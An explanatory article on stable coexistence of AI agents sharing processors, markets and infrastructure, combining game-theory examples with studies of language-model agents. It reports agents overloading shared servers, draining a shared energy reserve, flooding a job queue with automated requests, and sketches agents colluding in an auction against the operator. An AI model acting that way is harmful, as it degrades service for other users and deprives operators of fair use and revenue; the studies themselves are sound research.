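# How AI Agents That Share Compute, Markets or Infrastructure Can Coexist Stably

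## What stable coexistence means

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. It acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents with different principals increasingly send jobs to the same processors, call the same online services and bid in the same markets. The operator of such a shared resource runs it and can grant, limit or refuse access to it. Agents coexist stably when their use of the resource settles into a lasting pattern, even if their principals share no aims and have no reason to trust one another.

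The question of stable coexistence arises only where one agent's use of a resource leaves less for the others. This is true of processor time but not of a published formula, which any number of agents can use at once. A processor's capacity is the amount of use it can handle at one time, and overload is demand above that capacity.

For compute, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes many personal assistants that call one rate-limited API, an interface through which programs request a service. Each assistant can use the API heavily for its own user or hold back, and if too many use it heavily, the service slows down for everyone. For markets, *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of two assistants that try to book the same accommodation for the same date for different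 users. The infrastructure case has already happened. Willis and colleagues report that crawlers collecting training data for language models sent small code-hosting sites so many requests that some of them went down, although nobody had meant to attack them.

An arrangement is a pattern of use that determines when, where or how much each agent may use a shared resource. For example, two agents might use a processor on alternate nights, or an agent might be limited to a hundred requests a minute. An operator may impose the arrangement, the agents may negotiate it, or it may grow out of habit. Whether it lasts depends largely on what an agent stands to gain by breaking it.

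### Two agents and one processor

Agents A and B work for different principals and share one processor. Each night, they choose simultaneously whether to run a job or wait. An agent scores 10 if it runs alone and 0 if it waits. If both run on a machine that slows down (the slowdown version), both jobs run slowly and each agent scores 2. If the machine crashes instead (the crash version), both jobs fail and each agent loses 2.

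| Tonight | Slowdown version | Crash version |
|---|---|---|
| One runs, the other waits | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 |
| Both run | 2 each | −2 each |
| Both wait | 0 each | 0 each |

If the agents alternate, each gets 10 one night and 0 the next, an average of 5 in either version. The pair can never earn more than 10 a night between them, so no other pattern would make both better off. (Agents that choose at random collide on some nights and leave the processor idle on others.)

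The standard tool for judging whether a pattern will hold is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each agent, from which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. On a single night in the slowdown version, A gets 10 by running if B waits and 2 if B runs, but 0 by waiting in either case. A should therefore run whatever B does. The same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to run and get 2 each, less than half of what they would average by taking turns. This is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by taking more whatever the others do, but all lose if all do so. The loss here is relative to taking turns, since both agents would do even worse, getting 0 each, if they waited on the same night.

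In the crash version, A does better to wait if B runs, since 0 is better than −2, and better to run if B waits. Leaving random choice aside, the game has two equilibria, one with A running alone and one with B running alone. Once both agents know whose night it is, neither has a reason to deviate. This makes the game a coordination problem, in which each agent wants to keep to the arrangement if the others do. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) uses a closely related game, in which any number of agents draw on a supply of fixed capacity. Each agent prefers to receive a unit at every step but also prefers not to add to an overload.

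Suppose the agents are alternating nights and tonight is A's turn. In the crash version, B would lose 2 by running, so the schedule needs little more than a calendar that both agents can read. In the slowdown version, B would gain 2 by running, and A's payoff would drop from 10 to 2. A fine could deter B if it exceeds 2 and B is certain to pay it. If the operator catches only one violation in four, the fine must exceed 8. To impose fines, the operator also needs logs, a way to tell the agents apart and the power to collect. It could instead block B's job. Agents that care enough about later nights can sometimes keep the schedule going without an operator, because an agent that runs on the other's night may lose its own future turns.

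The operator partly controls the payoffs. If it charges each agent 4 whenever both run, the slowdown payoff of 2 becomes −2, which turns the social dilemma into a coordination problem. The operator then only has to know that two jobs ran, and no longer needs to know whose night it was. Designers normally want a machine to degrade gracefully under overload, but this also gives an agent a reason to run its job on another agent's night.

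A coordination problem is easier to manage than a social dilemma, but the agents still need a way to agree. A and B would each like to run every night, so if they are asked to announce their plans, both may say "I run tonight". They need a tie-breaker, such as the date, a coin flip or a place in a queue. The resulting schedule is self-enforcing because an agent that broke it would lose more than it gained.

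### Four tests of stability

A Nash equilibrium only guarantees that no agent can gain by changing its own strategy while everything else stays the same. But shared systems also have outages, take on new users, and gain or lose hardware. Stability therefore requires four tests, and an arrangement can pass some and fail others.

1. No agent gains by deviating alone.
2. The pattern returns after a disturbance.
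3. It survives new or replaced agents.
4. It survives a change in capacity.

A pattern can recur reliably even when an agent would do better by departing from it alone. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment in which nine language-model agents each had one job and one last chance to submit it to one of two simulated servers. One server could take six jobs and the other two. In all 24 groups that ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, every agent chose the larger server, which turned three jobs away while the smaller one stood idle. This was not an equilibrium, because each agent had a six-in-nine chance of success at the larger server and would have been certain of success if it alone had switched to the smaller one. Not knowing how many others were competing does not explain the agents'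 choice, since agents on this model chose the same way when Ezaki and colleagues told them that nine were still active.

Whether a pattern recovers from a disturbance depends on the exact rule that produces it. Suppose agents A and B take turns running at night. They could follow a fixed schedule, with A running on odd-numbered nights and B on even-numbered ones. Or each could follow a reactive rule and run if and only if the other ran the night before. Both rules produce perfect alternation. Now suppose B runs by mistake on one of A's nights. Under the fixed schedule, alternation resumes the next night. Under the reactive rule, each agent sees that the other ran, so both run every night from then on, for as long as they keep to the rule. The rule causes this failure, since the payoff for each combination of actions hasn't changed.

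New agents arrive whenever a principal changes models or an operator signs up a customer. If two agents take odd and even nights, a third has no night, whereas a queue can admit one. Newcomers may also bring their own conventions. Researchers simulate this with a "committed minority", a group of agents that keep to a rival convention whatever the others do. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), language-model agents that had settled on a shared name for something kept using it indefinitely when left alone, but a large enough committed group switched the whole population to its own name. The share needed was 2% of the population in one case with Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 67% in another with its Llama-2-70b-Chat.

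Those models are old, and their percentages should not be assumed to hold for current ones. The spread between the two figures matters more than either one, because it means a convention's robustness has to be measured for the agents that will use it. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) gives a precise way to measure it. The method starts the population in full agreement, plants a fixed fraction of committed agents, repeats the run 200 times, and finds the smallest fraction at which the population flips in half of the runs.

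An increase in capacity can also disrupt a stable pattern. If the operator installs a second processor, A and B no longer have any reason to alternate, because whichever agent is sitting out would gain 10 by running. They should abandon the old schedule, but the move to a good new one can go wrong. The crowding that Ezaki and colleagues observed arose during such a move. The larger server had recovered from an outage, but the status report ran two rounds late and still listed it as unavailable. Shown a record of one successful request, agents on four of the five models tested (two from OpenAI, two from Anthropic) sent 859 of 864 requests to the recovered server and finished about six of a possible eight jobs. Agents on the fifth model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and finished 4.88 on average. These groups had only one round left, so the result shows how agents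 first react to changed capacity, not where they would eventually settle. With one more round, agents on the two models that the researchers retested lost no work.

Capacity per agent can matter more than the agents' intelligence. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents compete for a resource that could serve between one and six of them. Populations of varied models that adjusted to experience kept overload near zero when capacity exceeded about 60% of the number of agents. When capacity was below about half the number of agents, they overloaded the resource more often than agents that decided by tossing weighted coins. One of the paper's examples is seven electric cars, which might share five charging points smoothly but do badly with two. The experiment used language models small enough to run on a cheap device, so the threshold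 may be different for larger ones.

### Stable but wasteful, unfair or stuck

None of the four tests measures how good an arrangement is. In the slowdown version, both agents running every night is thoroughly stable, but it yields only 4 a night out of a possible 10. Efficiency is what the agents jointly get divided by the most they could get, which here is 0.4. Populations can drift into a stable but inefficient state. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users whose assistants had either selfish or collective instructions. Users copied the model and instructions of others whose assistants had earned more. When the assistants played in larger groups, selfish instructions took over and total earnings settled at a low level.

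Fairness concerns how agents divide what there is. The usual measure in computing comes from three engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation, Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation*. For n agents, with x standing for the amount each receives, the Jain index is

(sum of x)² / (n × sum of x²)

If A and B alternate for ten nights, each gets five, and the index is 10² / (2 × 50) = 1. If A takes all ten, the index is 10² / (2 × 100) = 0.5, the lowest possible score for two agents, because the minimum for n agents is 1/n. A score of 0.5 means something different among a hundred agents, where it results when fifty share everything equally and the other fifty get nothing. *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (2025) lists load balancing and congestion control among the index's uses.

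The index accepts only non-negative amounts, so for the crash version one would count nights or finished jobs, not payoffs. If A has paid for twice B's share, Jain, Chiu and Hawe first divide each agent's allocation by its entitlement, so a two-to-one split in A's favor scores 1. If A runs for five nights and B for the next five, the index is 0.5 after A's run and 1 at the end. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) refers to a stricter standard for such sequences, which requires fairness after every round. The index also doesn't measure waste, so two agents that slow each other down every night still score 1.

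In the opposite case, one agent dominates, and the outcome is efficient and stable but lopsided. Suppose that in the crash version A runs every night and B always waits. The processor is never idle, the pair earns the full 10, and B loses 2 on any night it tries to run. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes monopolisation, where a few agents capture most of a scarce resource, from overreach, where many agents together request more than it can supply. The remedy for overreach is to reduce total use, while the remedy for monopolisation is to divide the same use differently.

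Some agents can also do well while the system fails. In Johnson's experiment, with capacity for one agent in seven, one camp won 84% of its rounds although the resource was overloaded 91.5% of the time. Any agent that held back during an overload scored a win, so the camp succeeded by guessing well when to stay away rather than by seizing the resource.

A deadlock is stable but useless. Suppose jobs A and B each need both the processor and a block of memory. A holds the processor and is waiting for the memory, while B holds the memory and is waiting for the processor. Neither job can proceed, the state can last indefinitely, and no meter would show an overload. Computer scientists have studied this circular wait since 1965, when Edsger Dijkstra described philosophers at a round table who each hold one fork and wait for a neighbour's. *DPBench* (2026) tests language-model agents on this problem.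 The danger comes from several agents trying to take resources at once. When the agents acted one at a time, four of the six tested never deadlocked, though with so few runs their true deadlock rate could be as high as 16%.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' goals and by whether their cooperation is desirable. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act together. Conflict occurs when agents whose goals differ but partly overlap fail to cooperate. Collusion is undesirable cooperation, typically at the expense of someone outside the group.

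Agents have "the same goal" here only if they win or lose together, as teammates do, so two agents competing for a prize that only one can win do not share a goal. In the report's example of miscoordination, one language model had learnt American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another had learnt Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Either convention works when all drivers follow it, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40.

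By this definition, a crash on the processor is conflict, even though the crash version is a coordination problem. Whether something is a coordination problem depends on the incentives once an arrangement exists, while miscoordination occurs only between agents that wanted the same outcome all along. The same crash would be miscoordination if one principal owned both A and B and cared only about the number of finished jobs. The line between conflict and miscoordination is not sharp. Hammond and colleagues are willing to count two self-driving cars with different owners as having nearly the same goal, because the harm to either from a collision would far outweigh any gain from getting ahead.

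Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome that falls short of the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. A crash falls short on the night it happens, since both agents would have been better off waiting. The slowdown, in which each agent gets 2, is on the frontier for a single night, because every alternative leaves at least one agent with less. It falls short over several nights, when both could have averaged 5. They expect miscoordination to recede as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They do not expect the same of conflict, because greater ability may also make an agent better at pursuing its own interests.

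Collusion can produce the same pattern of use as successful coexistence. Suppose the operator auctions each night's processor time, and A and B take turns staying out of the auction so that the other wins at a low price. They still alternate nights, as before, with a Jain index of 1 and no idle nights, but the operator earns less than it would if they bid against each other.

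## What happens when agents choose independently

Agents A and B can alternate nights only if they can tell whose night it is. If they have no calendar, exchange no messages and keep no record of earlier nights, nothing distinguishes A's position from B's. Any reason for A to run tonight is then an equally good reason for B to run, so the two can end up doing different things only by chance.

### Tossing coins for a processor

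In the crash version of the processor example, an agent gets 10 if it runs alone, loses 2 if both run and crash, and gets 0 if it waits. If B runs with probability p, A can expect 10(1 − p) − 2p from running. When p is 5/6, this equals 0, the same as A would get by waiting. If both agents run with probability 5/6, neither can gain by changing its own probability. This is the game's only symmetric equilibrium, in which both agents behave alike.

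Over 36 nights, on average, the agents collide on 25, one of them runs alone on ten, and the processor is idle on one. The ten successful jobs earn 100 in total, but the agents lose a combined 4 in each of the 25 crashes, which also comes to 100. Each agent therefore averages 0 a night, the same as if it never ran a job. If they alternated, each would average 5.

A larger loss from each crash makes crashes rarer but leaves the agents no better off. If each agent lost 10 in a crash instead of 2, both would run with probability 1/2 and collide on one night in four. They would still average 0, because an agent only randomises when running and waiting have the same expected payoff, and the payoff from waiting is 0.

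Both agents would gain if they ran less often and kept to it. If each ran with probability 5/12, each would average about 2.1 a night, the most that two independent agents using the same probability can get. But if one agent did this, the other could average 5 by running every night, so neither has a reason to hold back.

With more agents, the number that turn up varies from round to round. Suppose seven agents compete for two places and each tries with probability 2/7, so that two of them try on average. The chance of overload is one minus the chance that zero, one or two agents try:

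1 − [(5/7)⁷ + 7 × (2/7) × (5/7)⁶ + 21 × (2/7)² × (5/7)⁵] ≈ 0.32

Exactly two agents try in another 32% of rounds, and at least one place is empty in the rest. If no agent is served during an overload, the group completes an average of 0.9 jobs a round. With a schedule that admitted two agents at a time, the group would complete two jobs a round and never overload the resource. Halving each agent's probability to 1/7 cuts overloads to 6.5% of rounds, but no agent tries in a third of all rounds, and average output falls to 0.8 jobs a round.

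### The crowded bar

The economist W. Brian Arthur made this kind of problem famous in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994). His example was El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is only worth visiting when it isn't crowded. Everyone has to predict how many others will go, but a prediction that everyone shares turns out wrong. If they all expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is crowded.

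In *Emergence of cooperation and organization in an evolutionary game*, Challet and Zhang (1997) turned the bar problem into the minority game, in which agents repeatedly pick one of two options and those on the less popular side win. According to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, they showed that simple agents can keep attendance close to capacity if their strategies differ enough. The economist Duncan Whitehead later found that agents learning by trial and error sort themselves into regulars and permanent absentees, which prevents overcrowding but shuts some agents out.

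*Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a simulation of 20 language-model agents around a bar with a crowding threshold of 60%. The agents could talk to one another, and attendance settled slightly above the threshold.

In the bar game, the group's total payoff tended to fall when agents could see more of each other's past choices. Ilami and Heydari (2026) found this in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, using ten copies of one small model (Qwen2.5, with seven billion parameters) over 20 rounds. By default, each agent saw only a summary of the group's last result. The experimenters then added links that each let one agent see another's past choices, varying the number from zero to all 90 possible links.

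Ilami and Heydari attribute this to what they call coupling. In the bar game, agents tended to do the opposite of what the peers they watched had just done, so agents that had seen the same crowd were likely to stay away together and then return together. In games where agents gain by doing the same thing, links tended to help or do no harm. The pattern held across six games, but all the agents ran on one model, and the payoffs did not fall steadily with each added link.

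### Seven small models

Johnson's seven agents overloaded their resource less often than agents choosing by coin toss when capacity was plentiful, and more often when it was scarce. How far this result extends depends on how he built the agents. They ran on six old language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 to 410 million parameters each (two agents used the same model). Each round, a model received a string of digits showing how many agents had tried to use the resource in recent rounds, and it predicted the next digit. Separate code added up the model's probabilities for every number from zero to the capacity. The sum, f, is the implied probability that there will be room.

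Each agent also had a disposition d between 0 and 1, which determined how it used the forecast:

probability of trying = d × f + (1 − d) × (1 − f)

An agent with d = 1 tends to try when its model predicts spare capacity, and an agent with d = 0 tends to try when its model predicts excess demand. Agents scored +1 for trying if demand stayed within capacity and −1 if it didn't. The scores were reversed for holding back.

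Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

1. independent coin-tossers;
2. identical models whose dispositions adapt to wins and losses;
3. different models with fixed dispositions;
4. different models with adapting dispositions;
5. the same as level 4, plus a rule that groups agents with similar dispositions.

He calculated the overload rates for the first two levels and simulated the other three, using 20 random seeds of 500 rounds at each capacity from one to six. The curves for all five levels crossed where capacity was about half the population. They crossed in roughly the same place in runs with 11 and 15 agents.

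Johnson explains the crossover by the size of the groups. At level 5, the seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one loner. With two places, a group of three causes an overload whenever all its members try at once, but four places can hold the group and the loner. Grouping also limits how many agents try at once, which helps when places are scarce and hurts when they are plentiful. With 15 agents, the grouping rule cut overload by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was 40% of the population and raised it by 8.9 points when capacity was 67%.

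The coin-tossers had an advantage because Johnson set their probability to capacity divided by population, and the language-model agents knew neither number. Coins set this way overload the resource in 26% to 36% of rounds at every capacity from one to six. The crossover is therefore roughly where the adaptive agents' overload rate falls below about a third. For the grouped agents, that rate exceeds 90% when capacity is one.

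Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging points to install identical cheap software in all the cars. This works if the software is set up for the correct number of cars and charging points. If the fleet grew to 14 and each car still tried to charge with probability 2/7, the cars would overload the chargers in 81% of rounds. The advice also depends on nobody altering the software. Under the experiment's scoring, if the other six cars each tried with probability 2/7, a car that always tried would win 45% of its rounds and one that always held back would win 23%. An owner would therefore gain by making the car try more often.

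The experiment is also weak evidence that AI agents form tribes on their own. At level 5, separate code assigned agents to groups, tracked their loyalty and moved them when it ran low. Johnson acknowledges that agents might not develop such groups without this code. Learning was also limited, since it changed only d, not the language models. He defends the small models as realistic for devices that work offline.

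### Larger models in the same game

Dhwanil Mori and Johnson had already tried larger models in a companion study, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*. They ran 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four agents and one or two places. Unlike the seven small models, these agents knew the capacity and the number of players. They also saw attendance over the last five to ten rounds.

When four agents shared a resource with room for only two, agents on the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds. Agents on smaller models from the same three companies overloaded it in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by tossing a fair coin, the expected rate would have been 31.25%.

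The coin is a demanding benchmark, because it minimises neither overload nor an individual agent's losses. Mori and Johnson told the agents to maximise their own payoff, using the same scoring as in the seven-agent experiment. Against three coin-tossers, an agent that always tries wins half its rounds, while one that always holds back wins an eighth. Self-interested agents will therefore try more than half the time. In the symmetric equilibrium, each tries about 65% of the time and overload occurs in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models came close to that overload rate, so their result looks more like selfish play than a failure of reasoning, but the larger models did clearly worse.

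It is uncertain whether model size caused the difference. Mori and Johnson varied the agents' personalities and the method of adding randomness along with the models, and they accept that this may have distorted the comparison. Their breakdown of the agents is also hard to reconcile with the 72.5% figure. In the four-agent runs with large models, 19 of 20 agents fell into a cluster whose members took part in an overload in 21% of rounds on average. An overload needs at least three of the four agents, so if 72.5% of rounds were overloaded, the average agent would have taken part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds.

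Personality made a larger difference than model size. In runs with three large-model agents and one place, agents described as cautious overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds, and agents described as optimistic did so in 89%. A principal who adds one encouraging sentence to an assistant's instructions could therefore affect everyone who shares the resource.

### Why copies crowd together

If agents tend to make the same choice at the same time, demand swings more widely. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* gives the variance of total demand, a measure of how widely it spreads around its average, for N agents that each try with probability p:

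variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match. For seven agents with p = 2/7, the variance is 1.4 if their choices are independent and 10 if they always match.

Correlation can make overload less likely, contrary to what Mori and Johnson conclude. Seven agents that always make the same choice, with p = 2/7, overload two places in 29% of rounds, slightly less often than independent agents. They still do far more damage, because all seven arrive at once in those rounds and nobody comes in the others. If an overload means nobody gets served, they never complete a job.

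Agents can also crowd a resource without making correlated choices, if they all try to use it too often. The three optimists' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round. Three fully independent agents that each tried 80% of the time would overload a single place in 90% of rounds, about as often as the optimists did.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes similar crowding among newer models. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, its context (the text it is given) and its scaffolding (the software that connects the model to tools). When all three are the same or similar, agents tend to make the same choices, even when they have a huge number of options. In one experiment, 30 agents on the same model started work on a computer game at the same moment. Each had to name its own branch (a separate line of work in the shared code), and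 18 chose "mvp-game-loop".

Agents' tendency to make the same choice is a nuisance when they pick a branch name, but it can also exhaust a shared resource. Anthropic also had agents manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up background programs that requested service 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests.

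These failures have different causes. The agents that picked the same branch name gained nothing from it, and a random suffix would have made the names different. In the queue, an agent that asks more often is more likely to get the next free slot, so each has a reason to keep asking even when it knows the others are doing the same. This is closer to a social dilemma, and making the agents more varied would not remove the incentive to keep asking.

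More careful reasoning doesn't reliably lead copies to choose differently either. If every agent works out that the others will choose the larger server and switches to the smaller one, they all end up on the smaller one. A random draw can separate them, and Mori and Johnson found that randomising the final decision works better than raising a model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its choice of words is.

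Anthropic expects agents from different companies, with different histories, to vary more in their behavior than the copies in its tests, but it still expects many agents facing the same situation to act more alike than people would. The 2.4 million requests came from a single run, which is evidence of how bad such a failure can get but not of how often it happens.

### Resources that regrow

An overloaded processor is as good as new the next night, but some resources carry the effects of overuse forward. A shared battery is one example, and a fishery is the classic one. The standard model tracks the stock S, the amount left at the start of each round:

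next S = S + r × S × (1 − S/K) − H

K is the resource's maximum stock, r is its growth rate, and H is the total the agents take each round. Growth is zero when the stock is empty or full and peaks at r × K/4 when it is half full, so no group can keep H above that amount indefinitely.

A reserve that holds up to 60 units, starts with 30 and has a growth rate of 0.611 can regrow at most 9.17 units a round. If four agents together take 11 units a round, the stock falls to 28.2 after one round, 26.3 after two and 24.3 after three. The decline then speeds up, because a smaller stock regrows less. Only 1.9 units remain after nine rounds, and the agents empty the reserve in the tenth. If they took 9 units a round instead, the stock would rise to about 34 and stay there, and by the twelfth round they would have taken more in total.

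The best-known early test of language-model agents on this problem was GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. Most of the groups they tested failed to preserve the resource. Researchers have since repeated and extended the simulation, and *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) builds on it, but the original results come from models now several generations old.

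*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) describes a more recent test, using the reserve in the example above. Four agents each managed a household with surplus electricity by day and unmet demand at night. An agent could store its surplus, give some to the shared reserve, reduce its own demand or draw on the reserve. Each agent was told to keep its own supply running and warned that heavy use could reduce later capacity, but was not asked to cooperate. The agents could see the state of the reserve but could not communicate or see what the others had taken.

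The researchers kept demand at 11 units a round and varied only the reserve's growth rate. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. Each group had four copies of one model, and each condition had ten runs of 24 rounds. When the reserve could regrow at least as much as the households needed, all three models preserved it. When demand exceeded peak regrowth by 20%, the agents emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs.

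The reserve ran out later than in the simple example, after 14 to 20 rounds on average, partly because households could add energy and cut demand. At least 93% of the backup electricity they had to take from the grid came in the second half of the run, so the agents that drained the reserve were also the ones harmed by its loss.

Selfishness alone may not explain why the language models drained the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what self-interested households would do at different levels of patience. Households that valued each round 95% as much as the one before would preserve the reserve in every condition. At 90%, they would drain it when demand exceeded peak regrowth, much as the language models did. Electricity ten rounds ahead is worth 60% as much as electricity now at the 95% rate, compared with 35% at the 90% rate.

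The language models acted as if they were impatient, but the experiment can't show why. They may have planned badly, misunderstood regrowth or failed to coordinate. More reasoning effort greatly reduced depletion for Gemini but did not help GPT or Grok. The calculation assumes that a unit of backup electricity is twice as bad as a unit of reduced demand, and that each household follows a fixed rule indefinitely. Different assumptions could change the point at which households switch from preserving the resource to draining it.

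### Why larger groups do worse

Willis and colleagues studied what happens as the number of agents grows. They had three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) write strategies in plain language and then turn them into code. Half of the strategies followed selfish instructions and half followed collective ones. Because the code could run without calling the model again, they could test groups of up to 256 agents.

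In one of their games, agents share a resource that regrows. In each of 20 rounds, an agent takes either a restrained share or twice as much. If everyone takes the restrained share, half the stock remains and the resource regrows completely. If everyone takes double in the first round, nothing remains and the resource never recovers.

A lone heavy user harms itself much less in a large group. If all four agents in a small group show restraint, each collects 40 units over the game. If one always takes double, it collects about 46 and the other three get 23 each, because the stock shrinks. In a group of 64, a lone heavy user hardly affects the stock and collects about 79, while the others still get just over 39 each. The gain from taking double rises from 15% to 97% under the same rules.

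Willis and colleagues ran their simulation, in which users copy more successful peers, on the regrowing resource and two other games. In the public goods game, the group doubles all contributions and shares them equally. In the collective risk game, everyone gets a benefit if at least half the group contributes. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of copying. Efficiency ranges from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

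| Game | Efficiency, groups of 4 | Efficiency, groups of 64 | Users with collective instructions, groups of 4 | Users with collective instructions, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Regrowing resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Willis and colleagues suggest another reason small groups do better in the public goods and regrowing-resource games. By chance, a group of four will sometimes consist entirely of agents with collective instructions, but a group of 64 almost never will. The high earnings of these all-collective groups encourage other users to copy those instructions.

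The simulation leaves out much that could slow the decline. Its agents cannot communicate or recognise one another, and its users care only about payoffs and can switch models for free. But agents can also do poorly without selfish instructions. When 64 Gemini agents shared the regrowing resource and all had collective instructions, they reached only 50% efficiency.

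## Taking turns: separation in time

Agents usually overload a processor or server by using it at the same time. Time separation prevents this by having them take turns. It helps less with a resource that regrows, because spacing out withdrawals doesn't stop agents from depleting it. In the simplest case, agents alternate nights on one processor. Engineers use several other methods, which differ in what each agent has to know, who maintains the order of turns and how much damage a stalled agent does.

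### Five methods

A fixed rotation divides time into slots and gives each of n agents every nth slot. Each agent must know its place in the rotation, the number of agents and the time. Nobody has to keep a list of turns, but the agents' clocks must agree, because an agent whose clock is ten minutes fast will start its job in another agent's slot. If an agent stalls before its slot, the slot goes unused and the rotation continues. If it stalls during a job, the job can run into the next slot unless the operator stops it.

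A queue is a list of waiting jobs, and the job at the front goes next. An agent only has to know where to submit its job. The operator usually keeps the list and must be able to recover it after a crash. Agents with nothing to run stay off the list, so the processor never sits idle while a job is waiting. But if the job at the front hangs, everything behind it waits until the operator removes the hung job.

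A lock gives one agent exclusive access to a shared resource until that agent releases the lock. An agent that requests the lock either gets it or learns that another agent has it. The system managing the lock must check that it is free and assign it in one indivisible step, or two agents could both find it free and proceed. A plain lock doesn't determine which agent goes next, so an unlucky agent can keep asking and never get it. If an agent crashes while holding the lock, no other agent can get access.

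A lease is a lock that expires. The computer scientists Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed leases in 1989 for computers that share files. The system that grants the lease and the agent that holds it both track the time, and the agent must renew the lease before it expires if it needs longer. A stalled agent can therefore block the others only until its lease ends. But an agent may pause and not notice that its lease has expired. Suppose an agent with a ten-minute lease starts a slow model call in the ninth minute, gets its answer in the fifteenth and writes to a shared file that is now leased to another agent. To prevent this, the system that grants the leases can number them in order, and the file system can refuse any write with a lower lease number than the highest it has received.

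In random retry, an agent tries to use the resource and, if it collides with another agent, waits for a random time before trying again. This requires no shared clock or list of agents, because each agent only has to know whether its own attempt succeeded. A stalled agent does no harm, because it stops trying. However, collisions waste some of the resource's capacity.

### A signal that everyone can see

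Agents with a calendar can take turns without communicating. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the general idea, now known as correlated equilibrium, in 1974. A device such as a clock, a coin or a traffic light recommends an action to each agent. The recommendations form a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by deviating from its own while the others follow theirs.

Suppose agents A and B both expect A to run on odd dates and B on even ones. In the crash version of the processor example, neither gains by breaking this schedule, and each averages 5 a night, compared with 0 when they randomise independently. The date helps only because both agents can see it and each knows how the other will respond, since it carries no information about the processor.

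A device can also make its recommendations privately. If seven agents compete for two places, a scheduler could tell two of them to go and five to wait. The five need to know only that both places are taken, not which agents have them. The group then completes two jobs a round, compared with an average of 0.9 when each agent tries independently with probability 2/7.

No signal can rescue the slowdown version on a single night, because an agent would still gain by ignoring a recommendation to wait.

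A clock is also not enough for identical agents to take turns. If A and B are copies of one program and both follow the rule "run on odd dates", they collide on every odd date and leave the processor idle on every even one. Any fixed rule has this problem when both copies receive the same input, so something has to differ between them. For example, if the operator gives one an odd account number and the other an even one, both can follow the rule "run when the date and your number are both odd or both even".

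Agents without distinct identities can create them with random draws. Two agents that each toss a fair coin get different results half the time, so they need two attempts on average to settle who goes first. Ten agents that each draw a number from 1 to 1,000 have about a 4% chance of a tie. The draw should come from ordinary code, because copies of a language model tend to make the same "arbitrary" choices, as Anthropic's branch-name experiment showed.

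### Whether language models alternate

Two agents without a shared schedule might still learn to take turns by watching each other. The usual test is Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. If both choose option J, the first player gets 10 and the second gets 7. If both choose F, the payoffs are reversed. If they choose differently, both get nothing. People who play it repeatedly often end up alternating between J and F together.

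In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play ten-round games. In one test, GPT-4, the strongest of the five, played against a simple program that alternated between two options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 chose its favourite in every round, so it matched the program in only half of them and scored 50 points. It would have scored 85 by following the program's alternation. GPT-4 could predict the alternation but didn't act on it. It coordinated better when the researchers had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

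The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses GPT-4, released in 2023, as the example of a model that fails to alternate. Later experiments with Battle of the Sexes mostly measure how often agents match. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents matched almost every time by the end of the game, GPT-4o agents matched moderately often, and Llama 3.1 405B agents remained largely uncoordinated. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) also found that GPT-4o agents went from almost never matching to matching moderately often without exchanging messages.

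Two agents can match in every round without taking turns. If both choose J in all ten rounds, one gets 100 points and the other 70. They may also match only because J comes first in the instructions. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which uses the same payoffs, guards against this with a version that swaps which player each option favours.

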